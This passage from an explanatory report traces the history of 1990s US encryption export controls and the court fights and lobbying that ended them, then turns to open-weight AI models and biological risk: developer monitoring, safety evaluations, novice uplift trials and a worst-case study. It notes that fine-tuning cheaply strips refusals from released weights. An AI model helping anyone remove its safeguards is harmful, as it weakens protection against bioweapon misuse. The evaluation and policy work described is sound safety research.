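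The book had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas, and Phil Karn subtitled his account of the case, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, "Only Americans Can Type!" Officials could have replied that typing in source code takes time and introduces mistakes, and that the control was meant to slow foreigners down. That defence had some force at first, but very little after the disk's contents appeared on an Italian site. Karn later told a cryptography mailing list that they were there by September 1994.

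Richey ruled against Karn in March 1996. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the executive branch put on the munitions list, and Richey called the dispute a "political question" for Congress and the President. He did consider whether the export rule violated the First Amendment, and found that it passed a test from a Supreme Court case about burning draft cards. That test allows some limits on speech if the government has a substantial reason unrelated to the message.

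An appeals court sent the case back to the lower court in 1997 because the government had moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Karn applied again, and Commerce refused to lift the controls on the disk. In February 1999, a new judge granted him a hearing and the right to demand evidence, as Karn (1999) reported in *Good news in my crypto case*. But new rules in January 2000 made the disk exportable, and Karn let the court dismiss the suit as moot. He wrote that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted", though he would have preferred to win the case.

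### Bernstein and the withdrawn opinion

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had noticed that the munitions list restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a piece of data into a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the data. He wrote Snuffle, a program less than four printed pages long that turned a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, his instructions in English or even his academic paper. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department said the paper had never needed a licence.

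Bernstein argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission to publish. American courts distrust such rules more than almost any other limit on speech. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December that the munitions rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. By then President Clinton had ordered the transfer of encryption controls to the Commerce Department. Patel found the Commerce rules "even less friendly to speech" and struck them down in August 1997, but her order did not take effect while the government appealed.

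On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the district judge's decision by two votes to one. Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to state ideas precisely and let colleagues check them. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine. She replied that a computer cannot run source code until a compiler has translated it. She also thought the government's argument was too broad, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and that would not entitle the government to require licenses for speech.

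After finding that the rules restricted speech, Fletcher asked whether they had the safeguards that the Supreme Court requires of any such licensing scheme. Under those safeguards, officials must decide within a short fixed time, the applicant must have quick access to a court, and the government must be the one to go to court and prove its case. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide, but it could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused a license could not challenge the decision in court.

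Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but he thought most people who obtained encryption code wanted to encrypt things with it and would never read it. He therefore saw exporting the code as closer to shipping a tool than to publishing an essay. In his view, Bernstein might have won a claim about his own work but should not have been able to overturn the rules for everyone. Nelson was probably right about how most people used the code. Fletcher would reply that a licensing system with no deadline also restricts the minority who use code to communicate, and that some of them had already begun to censor themselves.

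Fletcher's opinion stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug announced in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) that a majority of the court's judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. His order withdrew the opinion, so it no longer counted as precedent. The larger panel never heard the case. The government changed its rules in January 2000, and in April the court sent the dispute back to Patel.

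Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer assured Patel that researchers working together at a conference would not have to report every change to an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement" (quoted in Bernstein 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*).

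### Junger, and what the courts settled

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He worried about teaching encryption to foreign students, and he wanted to put some simple encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it included controlled software. A trial judge ruled against him in July 1998, for much the same reasons that Nelson later gave in *Bernstein*.

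On 4 April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court whose territory includes Ohio, unanimously reversed this ruling. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, which he compared to a musical score that most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He added that courts should still consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. National security can outweigh free speech, but the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. Martin did not decide whether the government had shown this, and he sent the case back so that the trial judge could consider the new rules.

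*Junger* is therefore the appeals ruling that survived, and it established within the Sixth Circuit that source code is protected speech. None of the three cases produced a lasting appeals ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code. The trial judges Patel and Richey had reached opposite answers, and their opinions do not bind other courts. The judges also did not extend their reasoning to object code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read, and this gap matters for model weights.

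*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a legal blog's comment on the outcome, accuses the government of softening its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The dates fit this account, since the government moved encryption to the Commerce Department weeks before Patel's ruling in December 1996 and issued the 2000 rules before the Ninth Circuit could rehear *Bernstein*. The timing explains why so much litigation produced little law, but it does not alone show that the government changed the rules for fear of losing in court, because companies and members of Congress were demanding the same changes.

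### The relaxation of the rules, 1996 to 2000

The transfer to Commerce in late 1996 changed less than it seemed to. The staff who handled encryption moved to Commerce too, and the Justice Department gained a say. Besides the temporary 56-bit offer, companies could now export products with keys of any length if they already had key recovery.

In September 1998 the administration began allowing companies to export 56-bit products without key recovery after a single review of each product. EFF, a non-profit group, had already broken a 56-bit key with its own machine two months earlier. Banks, insurers, health companies and online merchants could receive products with stronger encryption.

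The White House announced the major change a year later, on 16 September 1999, and the rules took effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, a company could export retail encryption with keys of any length to any non-government customer, except in seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. Sales to foreign governments still required a licence. In July 2000, a further change lifted that requirement for the governments of the European Union and eight other countries.

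An earlier draft of the January rules did not loosen controls on source code that programmers publish for anyone to use. After companies and privacy groups complained, the final version let people export such code without a licence if they charged no royalty for it. Kehl and colleagues consider this one of the most important steps because it ended years of doubt about programs like PGP.

This concession was legally modest. Posting encryption software online still counted as an export, but public source code was exempt from licensing. A later administration could remove the exemption because Congress had passed no law on the subject, so the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center kept asking for a statute.

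### Were the years of delay worth having?

The security agencies wanted to slow the spread of strong encryption, and did not claim that they could keep it from everyone. A State Department official told the court in *Bernstein* that its spread would help foreign intelligence targets, terrorists and drug smugglers to hide their messages. Other supporters of the controls pointed out that criminals had gone on using telephones for decades after the police learned to tap them, because telephones were cheap and convenient. Even a gang with its own cipher would have to deal with banks and airlines, and whatever encryption those companies used could expose it. On this reasoning, the agencies would keep gathering useful intelligence for as long as the encryption in ordinary products stayed weak.

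The best evidence that the controls delayed the spread of encryption comes from their critics. Diffie and Landau call them "remarkably effective" at reducing its use, both abroad and in the United States. In 2000 encryption still protected only a tiny share of the world's communications. Nobody can say how many years of delay the controls themselves added, because other factors also slowed adoption, such as the difficulty of adding encryption to existing networks and the lack of demand from buyers. The value of the intelligence is even harder to judge because the agencies kept most of the evidence secret. The agencies' claim that the controls caused delay is believable, but outsiders largely have to trust their claim that the benefits of the delay outweighed the harms.

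Some of the harm from the controls appeared long after they ended. To serve foreign customers in the 1990s, engineers built weak "export-grade" options into the software that secures web connections. One option used RSA keys of only 512 bits. RSA keys need to be much longer than the keys in the table above, because an attacker can split the public number into its primes without trying every possible key. Many servers and devices still contained the export-grade options in 2015.

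In March of that year, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on a cipher. An attacker between them could change the browser's request to ask for an export-grade key. The server supplied one, and many browsers accepted it because of a flaw. The attacker could then break the key within hours and read passwords and other private data. Apple and Android devices were vulnerable when they visited any of perhaps millions of websites. A second attack, Logjam, followed in May and used a similar trick against another method of agreeing on keys.

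Kehl and colleagues call both flaws a direct result of splitting encryption into domestic and export grades. This is mostly fair, because without the export rules there would have been no weak option to fall back on. But FREAK also required a programming error, and engineers had had fifteen years to remove the old ciphers. Researchers showed that the attacks were possible, but it is unknown how often anyone had carried them out. The people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whom the rules were never meant to expose.

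## Who joined the encryption coalition, and what made the government give way

The Clinton administration gave up the export controls and key escrow after six years of pressure from companies and campaigners who agreed on little besides their opposition to these policies. Congress never passed a law to end the controls or to forbid key escrow.

### The members and their motives

Opponents of the Clipper chip organised within a month of its announcement. On 14 May 1993, the Digital Privacy and Security Working Group sent President Clinton more than 100 questions about the plan (EFF 1993). The group included EFF and other privacy advocates, as well as Microsoft, IBM, RSA Data Security and the telephone company MCI.

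By 1997 the campaign had spread to the Republican right. That June the reporter Neil Munro profiled its members in the Washington Examiner's *The Cyberspace Liberation Front* (1997), and almost all of them had different reasons for supporting it. Grover Norquist, who ran the anti-tax group Americans for Tax Reform, saw encryption as protection from the tax authorities: "If the government knows X about you, it will tax X." Phyllis Schlafly of the Eagle Forum said she wanted to stop Vice President Al Gore, Attorney General Janet Reno and the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, from imposing a police state. Don Haines of the ACLU also distrusted the FBI, and thought it could rely instead on the computer records criminals leave behind.

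The companies wanted foreign customers. James Barksdale, who ran the browser company Netscape, said he was only trying to keep America's lead in the information age. RSA sold cryptography to other firms, which built it into products they hoped to export. Jarvis and Martin report that RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, spent a whole day with Bill Gates of Microsoft planning how to overturn the rules, and that Gates referred him to lobbyists with access to Clinton's inner circle.

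Senator Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, told Munro he wanted to keep the Internal Revenue Service out of his constituents' computers. Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) recalled that rural politicians also expected the internet to bring their voters information that distance had kept from them, which made them some of the technology industry's strongest supporters.

Munro showed how far apart the supporters in Congress were by listing their 1996 ratings from the American Conservative Union, which scores members from 0 to 100 on how often they vote its way:

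| Chamber | Conservative supporter | Score | Liberal supporter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | Bob Goodlatte | 95 | Zoe Lofgren | 5 |
| House | Bob Barr | 100 | Jerrold Nadler | 0 |
| Senate | Trent Lott | 95 | Patrick Leahy | 5 |
| Senate | Don Nickles | 100 | Barbara Boxer | 5 |

Some of the conservative support was probably partisan. The Internet History Podcast's *The NSA Tried This Before* points out that a party out of power tends to take a renewed interest in civil liberties, and that many Republicans distrusted federal agents after the deadly sieges at Ruby Ridge and Waco. Senator John Ashcroft of Missouri, one of the fiercest critics of Clinton's encryption policy, later served in the administration that greatly expanded surveillance after the September 11 attacks.

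In September 1997 the ACLU, Americans for Tax Reform, the Eagle Forum and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) signed a joint letter to the House Commerce Committee, which EPIC (1997) published as *Oxley-Manton Amendment 1997*. They admitted that they sometimes disagreed "emphatically with each other". Their examples of federal abuse appealed to different parts of the coalition, and included Ruby Ridge, the surveillance of civil rights leaders and the harassment of honest taxpayers.

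In March 1998 the companies set up a formal lobbying group, Americans for Computer Privacy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (1998), joined at the start and argued that export controls could not work if only one country imposed them. The free-market group Citizens for a Sound Economy, in *CSE Joins Coalition on Encryption*, said it shared the aim of worldwide competition. By October, Americans for Computer Privacy (1998) had more than 100 companies and 40 associations as members, including the National Rifle Association and the Louisiana sheriffs' association.

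The coalition's advisers included former heads of the CIA and the FBI, whom Lott, the Senate majority leader, named in a speech, *Media Campaign Helps Inform Congressional Action on Encryption* (Lott, 1998). In July 1997, William Crowell, then deputy director of the NSA, told Congress that a bill to loosen the encryption controls would do "irreparable harm to national security". A year later he was also advising the coalition, whose companies wanted the controls loosened.

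### The case for controls

The FBI led the other side, backed by the NSA, the Pentagon, the Treasury and many state and local police. The House Commerce Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997) fairly summarises their argument that the courts' existing power to let police intercept messages and seize files was useless if the police could not read what they collected. Officials also predicted that other governments would respond to freer American encryption exports by restricting imports.

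The armed forces had a separate worry because, according to the House National Security Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act of 1997* (1997), much of America's advantage in battle depended on reading enemy communications. The NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan, said that a substantial amount of the agency's significant intelligence came from sources that did not yet use encryption, and that many of them probably would if the controls ended.

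These fears were mostly about the future. Munro found both sides agreeing in 1997 that encryption had so far done little harm, though the police had begun to find criminals using it. Dorothy Denning, an adviser to the FBI, later recalled that the bureau "was not having all that much trouble dealing with crypto". The limited harm weakened the case for urgent action but does not show that the fears were wrong. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, told Jarvis and Martin in 2021 that criminals and terrorists were by then misusing strong encryption much as the agency had predicted.

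Supporters of controls also came from both parties. Senator Bob Kerrey, a Nebraska Democrat, drafted a bill that the administration favoured, and John McCain, the Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, took it up as the Secure Public Networks Act. It would have let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery, and products of any strength with an approved key recovery system. It would have encouraged key recovery within the United States but not required it. An aide to McCain told Munro that the government had to keep its options open because nobody could foresee how encryption would affect organised crime or banking.

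Even this did not satisfy Freeh, the head of the FBI, because Americans could still have used strong encryption without spare keys. On 3 September 1997 he told a Senate subcommittee that manufacturers and importers should have to build key recovery into every encryption product sold in the United States. Clipper's opponents had feared such a demand in 1993. The Congressional Research Service notes that Gore then described the proposal as the FBI's view and denied that the administration had changed its policy.

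### The 1996 National Research Council report

Congress had already sought independent advice. In May 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published the report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. The council recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption. It considered key escrow unproven and thought the government should experiment with it but not promote it aggressively.

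Kehl and colleagues call these conclusions "overwhelmingly pro-encryption", which is a little strong, since the council wanted export controls relaxed step by step, not eliminated. Officials had found it very useful to argue that the decisive evidence was secret, because outsiders could not easily answer them. The council rejected this argument and concluded that the public could debate encryption policy properly without classified information. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's president, thought the report had great influence in Washington because people there saw it as independent.

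### PRO-CODE and SAFE

Burns introduced the Promotion of Commerce On-Line in the Digital Era Act, or PRO-CODE, in the same month and tried again in 1997. The later version would have banned mandatory key recovery and required companies only to report most encryption exports within 30 days of shipping, instead of applying for a licence first. McCain's committee approved his own bill that summer but never filed the report needed to move it forward.

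The main fight was in the House, over the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, or SAFE. Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, introduced it in February 1997, with Lofgren, a California Democrat, as his closest ally. The bill would have guaranteed Americans the right to use and sell any encryption, prohibited mandatory key escrow and freed most commercial encryption from export licensing. More than 120 members had cosponsored it by June. The Judiciary and International Relations committees approved it with its main provisions intact.

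The bill then reached committees that worked closely with the military and the intelligence agencies. On 9 September the National Security Committee voted 45 to 1 to replace the export section. Under its version, the president would set the maximum strength of encryption that could be exported easily each year, and the secretary of defense would have to agree to anything stronger. Ronald Dellums, the committee's senior Democrat, and Curt Weldon, a Republican, sponsored the change.

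A serious flaw that the committee found in SAFE explains the lopsided vote better than deference to the Pentagon does. The bill required the government to approve exports of computers that contained widely available encryption software, so a company could have loaded such a program onto a supercomputer and forced the government to let the machine go abroad. In June the House had voted 332 to 88 to tighten controls on supercomputers. The administration preferred the committee's version to the original but still had "serious problems" with the veto for the secretary of defense, Under Secretary of Commerce William Reinsch told Reuters (1997).

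Two days later the Intelligence Committee went much further in changing the bill, which had been written to protect strong encryption. It approved its version by voice vote in a closed session, as Alan Davidson of CDT reported the same day in *House Committee Passes Domestic Crypto Controls* (1997). Under that version, anyone who sold encryption after January 2000 without a way for authorised people to get the plaintext immediately would have faced up to five years in prison (House Intelligence Committee, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption ("SAFE") Act of 1997*, 1997). The police could have decrypted messages without the suspect's knowledge. Americans could have kept the encryption they already owned.

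Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, and Thomas Manton, a New York Democrat, then proposed a similar requirement in the Commerce Committee, with the FBI's support. The committee postponed its vote by two weeks, which gave opponents time to lobby. Baker wrote to the chairman with his own concerns about the amendment, in a letter which the legal website Mondaq (1997) reproduces. Karen McCarthy, a Missouri Democrat, used the letter in the debate. Baker was the NSA's former general counsel, so his warning was harder to dismiss than one from the ACLU, although by then he was also advising private clients on encryption exports.

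On 24 September, the day of the vote, the reporter Declan McCullagh (1997) wrote that Oxley had seemed to have 32 to 34 votes the day before, on a committee of about 51. The committee rejected the amendment 35 to 16 (Seiger 1997, *Oxley/Manton defeated 35-16*). If McCullagh's count was right, about half of Oxley's supporters changed their minds within a day.

The ACLU was pleased that many members had cited privacy and free speech, according to a statement that McCullagh (1997) circulated. But the committee had also adopted a proposal from Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Rick White, a Washington Republican, for a national centre to help police forces decrypt evidence. Members could therefore vote against compulsory access without appearing to abandon the police. The committee then approved the bill by 44 to 6, with the export relief intact. It also kept a clause that made it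 a crime to use encryption to hide evidence of a felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison for a first offence. The ACLU and Eagle Forum had asked the committee in their letter to remove that clause.

SAFE now existed in five versions, and the House Rules Committee had to choose which, if any, would go to a vote of the full House. Its chairman, Gerald Solomon of New York, had once co-sponsored the bill. He now said it would not reach the floor without key recovery, according to a trade report that McCullagh (1997) forwarded as *Congress to compromise away crypto-rights, from ComDaily*. The Rules Committee took no action, and both SAFE and the FBI's version of it expired when that Congress ended.

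### Companies open to a deal

Munro predicted that the companies would desert their libertarian allies if the government made them a good enough offer. Ira Rubinstein, a lawyer for Microsoft, told him that the company would happily sell key recovery software as long as users could switch the feature off. Larry Ellison, the founder of the database company Oracle, spent a morning in Washington with intelligence and police officials and came away confident of what he called "a sane solution to this problem".

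On the morning of the Commerce Committee's vote, McCullagh passed on rumours that industry might accept limits on civil liberties in return for export relief. No deal followed, but the rumours were plausible, since dozens of companies had already joined the Key Recovery Alliance to get export licences. Bidzos belonged to the Alliance when he wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like handing the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He told Jarvis and Martin in 2021 that he had always thought there should be some capability for government access.

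In July 1998 thirteen companies offered a compromise of their own, which they called "private doorbells". With a court's approval, the police could have captured messages before the system encrypted them and sent them over the internet. Lott praised the idea as reasonable. The plan would not have required a store of spare keys, but it would have given the police access to messages that their senders believed were private.

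When Americans for Computer Privacy began work, three civil liberties groups, the ACLU, EFF and EPIC, welcomed it in a joint statement, published by EFF (1998), but insisted on export relief "for everyone, not simply mass-market producers". They also opposed the criminal penalties in every bill then before Congress. After the rules of January 2000 satisfied the computer industry, the three groups kept campaigning with little help from it.

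### How the coalition won without a law

The administration had begun to retreat in public by early 1998. In March, Gore wrote to Senator Tom Daschle that he wanted cooperative solutions and did not seek laws to control encryption within the United States. Soon afterwards, Commerce Secretary William Daley said the policy was right but its implementation had failed. Yet in September 1998 the government was still offering easier export rules to companies that built in key recovery or another way for a third party to obtain the plaintext.

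Goodlatte introduced SAFE again in February 1999 and gathered 257 co-sponsors, about 59 per cent of the House. McCain had also changed his position. In April he joined Burns, Leahy and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, in backing a bill that would have immediately raised the export limit to 64 bits and allowed exports of products using a new 128-bit federal standard by 2002.

In 1999 the House committees split as they had in 1997. Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations supported looser controls. Armed Services (formerly National Security) and Intelligence strengthened the president's power to restrict exports, and Intelligence retitled its version the *Encryption for the National Interest Act* (House Intelligence Committee, 1999). All five versions went to the Rules Committee on 23 July, and it again took no action. Eight weeks later the White House announced that it would remove most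 of the controls.

The coalition could win without a law because the companies wanted looser export rules, which the administration had written and could rewrite. Lott told the Senate in 1998 that the White House could modernise the policy "with the stroke of a pen". The FBI needed a new statute to make key recovery compulsory at home, so it lost whenever Congress failed to act.

This explains why the coalition did not need to pass SAFE, but not why the president gave way. Pressure from Congress was growing, but Clinton could still have vetoed the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 members in the House if everyone votes, and SAFE had 33 fewer sponsors than that.

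As a smaller consolation for the FBI, Clinton sent Congress a draft law on 21 September 1999 that would have given the bureau $80 million over four years for a technical centre to deal with encrypted evidence. The centre resembled the one that Markey and White had proposed two years earlier. Nobody introduced the draft in that Congress.

### What the participants remember

To find out why key escrow ended, Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people who had been involved and, in early 2021, interviewed the eleven who agreed. They concluded that the most important argument was that key escrow would shut American technology companies out of foreign markets.

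The best evidence for industry's influence comes from Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the administration's inter-agency committee on encryption until 1997. He called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He said officials heard privacy arguments but found the companies' arguments easier to take in. Denning also thought industry had played perhaps the largest role. Reinsch said no single cause explained the decision, but that everyone understood the policy could not work if the companies did not want it to.

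The companies' argument about foreign markets was partly about intelligence. McConnell recalled their warning that foreigners would buy encryption elsewhere and leave the government knowing less about what was going on. Reinsch accepted this. If foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, he preferred them to buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one that the US government knew nothing about. Officials could therefore give the companies what they wanted and still believe they were protecting national security.

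The evidence for lost sales was weaker than its influence suggests. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute estimated that the policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. That range is wide, and much of the total came from indirect effects. The same year, a committee of presidential advisers found a "palpable" commercial impact, because many business customers would not buy software without encryption. Dempsey told Jarvis and Martin that the claim that foreigners would distrust American products became "an almost immovable object", whether or not it was true.

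The US government wanted key recovery to become an international system, so that American products would not be the only ones with spare keys. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse the idea. Both Rotenberg and Kehl et al. describe this as a rejection, but the Congressional Research Service quotes the OECD's guidelines as saying that national policies "may allow" lawful access to keys, which left each government free to decide. The European Commission was much more negative that October, warning that people who feared monitoring might stay off the internet.

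Two of the eleven gave the courts more credit. Richard George, who was a technical director at the NSA, called the rulings on encryption code the "main driver" and said he had not seen industry as a big influence. He saw a country "up in arms about the privacy issue" behind the rulings. Rotenberg also thought the court decisions had influenced the government. There is some evidence of public anger. In a CNN/Time poll in March 1994, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the Clipper chip, and one petition against it gathered more than 50,000 signatures. But the administration kept pursuing escrow for years afterwards. McConnell said the policy papers he sent to senior officials and the president never mentioned the court cases as relevant.

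Jarvis and Martin doubt that George could see the companies' lobbying from his part of the NSA. The same caution applies to McConnell. The Justice Department reviewed his papers, and Jarvis and Martin suggest that the department may have kept quiet about the cases to protect a policy the FBI wanted. What the papers left out is therefore weak evidence about what officials feared.

The study has broader limits, and it acknowledges several of them. Former officials may be unable to discuss classified matters, and everyone involved has a reputation to protect. The interviews took place more than twenty years after the events. The eleven interviewees included Bidzos and a former software industry lobbyist, who both had reason to believe that lobbying worked. The group included no member of Congress, nobody from Microsoft and no FBI official.

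Another problem is that Jarvis and Martin place the end of key escrow in late 1997, although the government's export rules still rewarded key recovery a year later. Their interviewees gave little weight to Congress, which may be right for 1997, when the SAFE bill was stalled, but is less convincing for 1999, when a majority of the House had sponsored it. Jarvis and Martin make a good case that the companies' argument did the most to turn officials against escrow, but they say much less about why the government gave up the export controls when it did.

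Baker attributed the outcome to an alliance between technology companies and privacy groups, which fits the evidence better than an explanation based on industry or public opinion alone. He doubted that "a bunch of lefties" and academics could have beaten key escrow as a privacy issue. In his experience, "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins", while privacy groups without industry are not "anywhere near as formidable". He added that technology companies had long supported civil liberties groups for business reasons.

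### The wiretap law of 1994

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), passed in 1994 in the middle of the Clipper dispute, offers a rough test of Baker's claim. Congress passed it because the FBI worried that the move from analogue to digital telephone networks would make wiretaps harder. The act requires telephone carriers to build their systems so that the police can intercept calls when the law allows it.

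Privacy groups fought the bill and won an important exception. A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Congress also stated on the record that carriers could offer encryption they were unable to break. But the FBI got its central demand, and the government offered carriers money towards the cost of the work. The ACLU, EFF and EPIC still opposed that funding in 1998.

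The carriers were probably willing to settle because they sold service mainly to Americans, who could not easily switch to a foreign network to avoid wiretaps. The new rules therefore required engineering work, which the government could pay for. A software company that built key recovery into its products risked losing foreign customers for good, and a grant was unlikely to make up for that. Because the carriers were willing to settle, the privacy groups could narrow the law but not stop it.

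One case cannot prove Baker's rule, and the FBI won this one partly by leaving most encryption out of it. If Congress had told carriers to stop offering encryption they could not break, some carriers might have fought alongside the software companies.

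## Biological misuse and safeguards after weights are released

The fear that open-weight models will help someone make a biological weapon is mostly a prediction, as were the FBI's fears about encryption in the 1990s. The evidence for and against it comes from tests and experiments.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to monitor its use and ban accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic gave an example of these safeguards when it said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Companies that rent out access to an open-weight model could monitor some of its use, but they could not monitor anyone who runs a private copy.

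A closed developer can also strengthen its safeguards after launch. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, measured this in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Within about three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30 per cent more of the dangerous requests because Google added a filter to the service. It answered harmless questions as before. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous requests, so control over safeguards does not guarantee that they improve.

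Finally, the developer loses the power of recall, even if download sites agree to remove the weights.

The safeguards inside an open-weight model are weak protection against a determined user. Models learn to refuse requests through training, and further training, called fine-tuning, can remove those refusals for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. Some developers of closed models face a similar problem because they let customers fine-tune them, but these developers can inspect the results or withdraw the service.

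### The marginal-risk test

Losing control of a model does not by itself cause harm. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging releases by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools, models and information make possible. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company. Kevin Bankston, who had co-written the 2015 history of the encryption fight, was also an author.

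Their six-step test is suited to the question of whether an open-weight model would help a novice plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) examined this question before the American start-up released Beam, its first open-weight model.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who would misuse the model and how. Here it is a person with no scientific training who wants to recreate a pandemic virus.
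2. **Describe the existing risk.** Scientists have already reconstructed this virus and published accounts of the work, so some of the information is available without AI.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** A novice lacks laboratory skill, equipment and materials, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The analyst compares people who have the model with people who have only what was available before.
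5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** DNA companies could improve their screening, for example.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** A result for novices may not hold for trained biologists, or for next year's models.

For the fourth step, Reflection recruited 20 people without scientific or technical degrees. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored the plans against 14 criteria. The K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the K3 users and nine of the Beam users scored zero. One K3 user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

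Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support this, because every participant had an AI model and there was no internet-only group for comparison. It does suggest that Beam is no more helpful than K3, although twenty people are too few to be sure. The average score is also a poor guide to this danger. One capable person could do enormous harm, so a biosecurity official would most want to know about the participant who scored 56. If Beam's refusals held some people back, the trial also understates how much help a user could get from a copy that doesn't refuse.

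Reflection's baseline is reasonable for deciding on one release, since K3 would still have been available if Reflection had withheld Beam. But if every developer compares its model with the last one released, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any release failing the test. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, such as a closed release of the same model.

They also applied their test to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. On biology, they objected that a model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds little risk if the same information is on the internet. This was a fair criticism of the evidence in 2024, but it did not show that the models were safe, and they did not claim that it did. They acknowledged that the test does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers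 nobody has thought of.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on how much AI helps people beyond what the internet already offers comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work for eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

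Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Participants got safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no scientific instruction. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced each one.

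The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

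After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the work proved much harder than they expected. With so few successes, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

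Even so, the result was a surprise. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the study's researchers for the evaluation group METR (2026). Participants may not have known what to ask or when an answer was wrong, and the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

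Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. This is only a judgement, and a fivefold effect is well above the plausible range from the 2025 trial.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Ordinary tests of an open-weight model can understate its risks because an attacker can modify it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and gave it web access.

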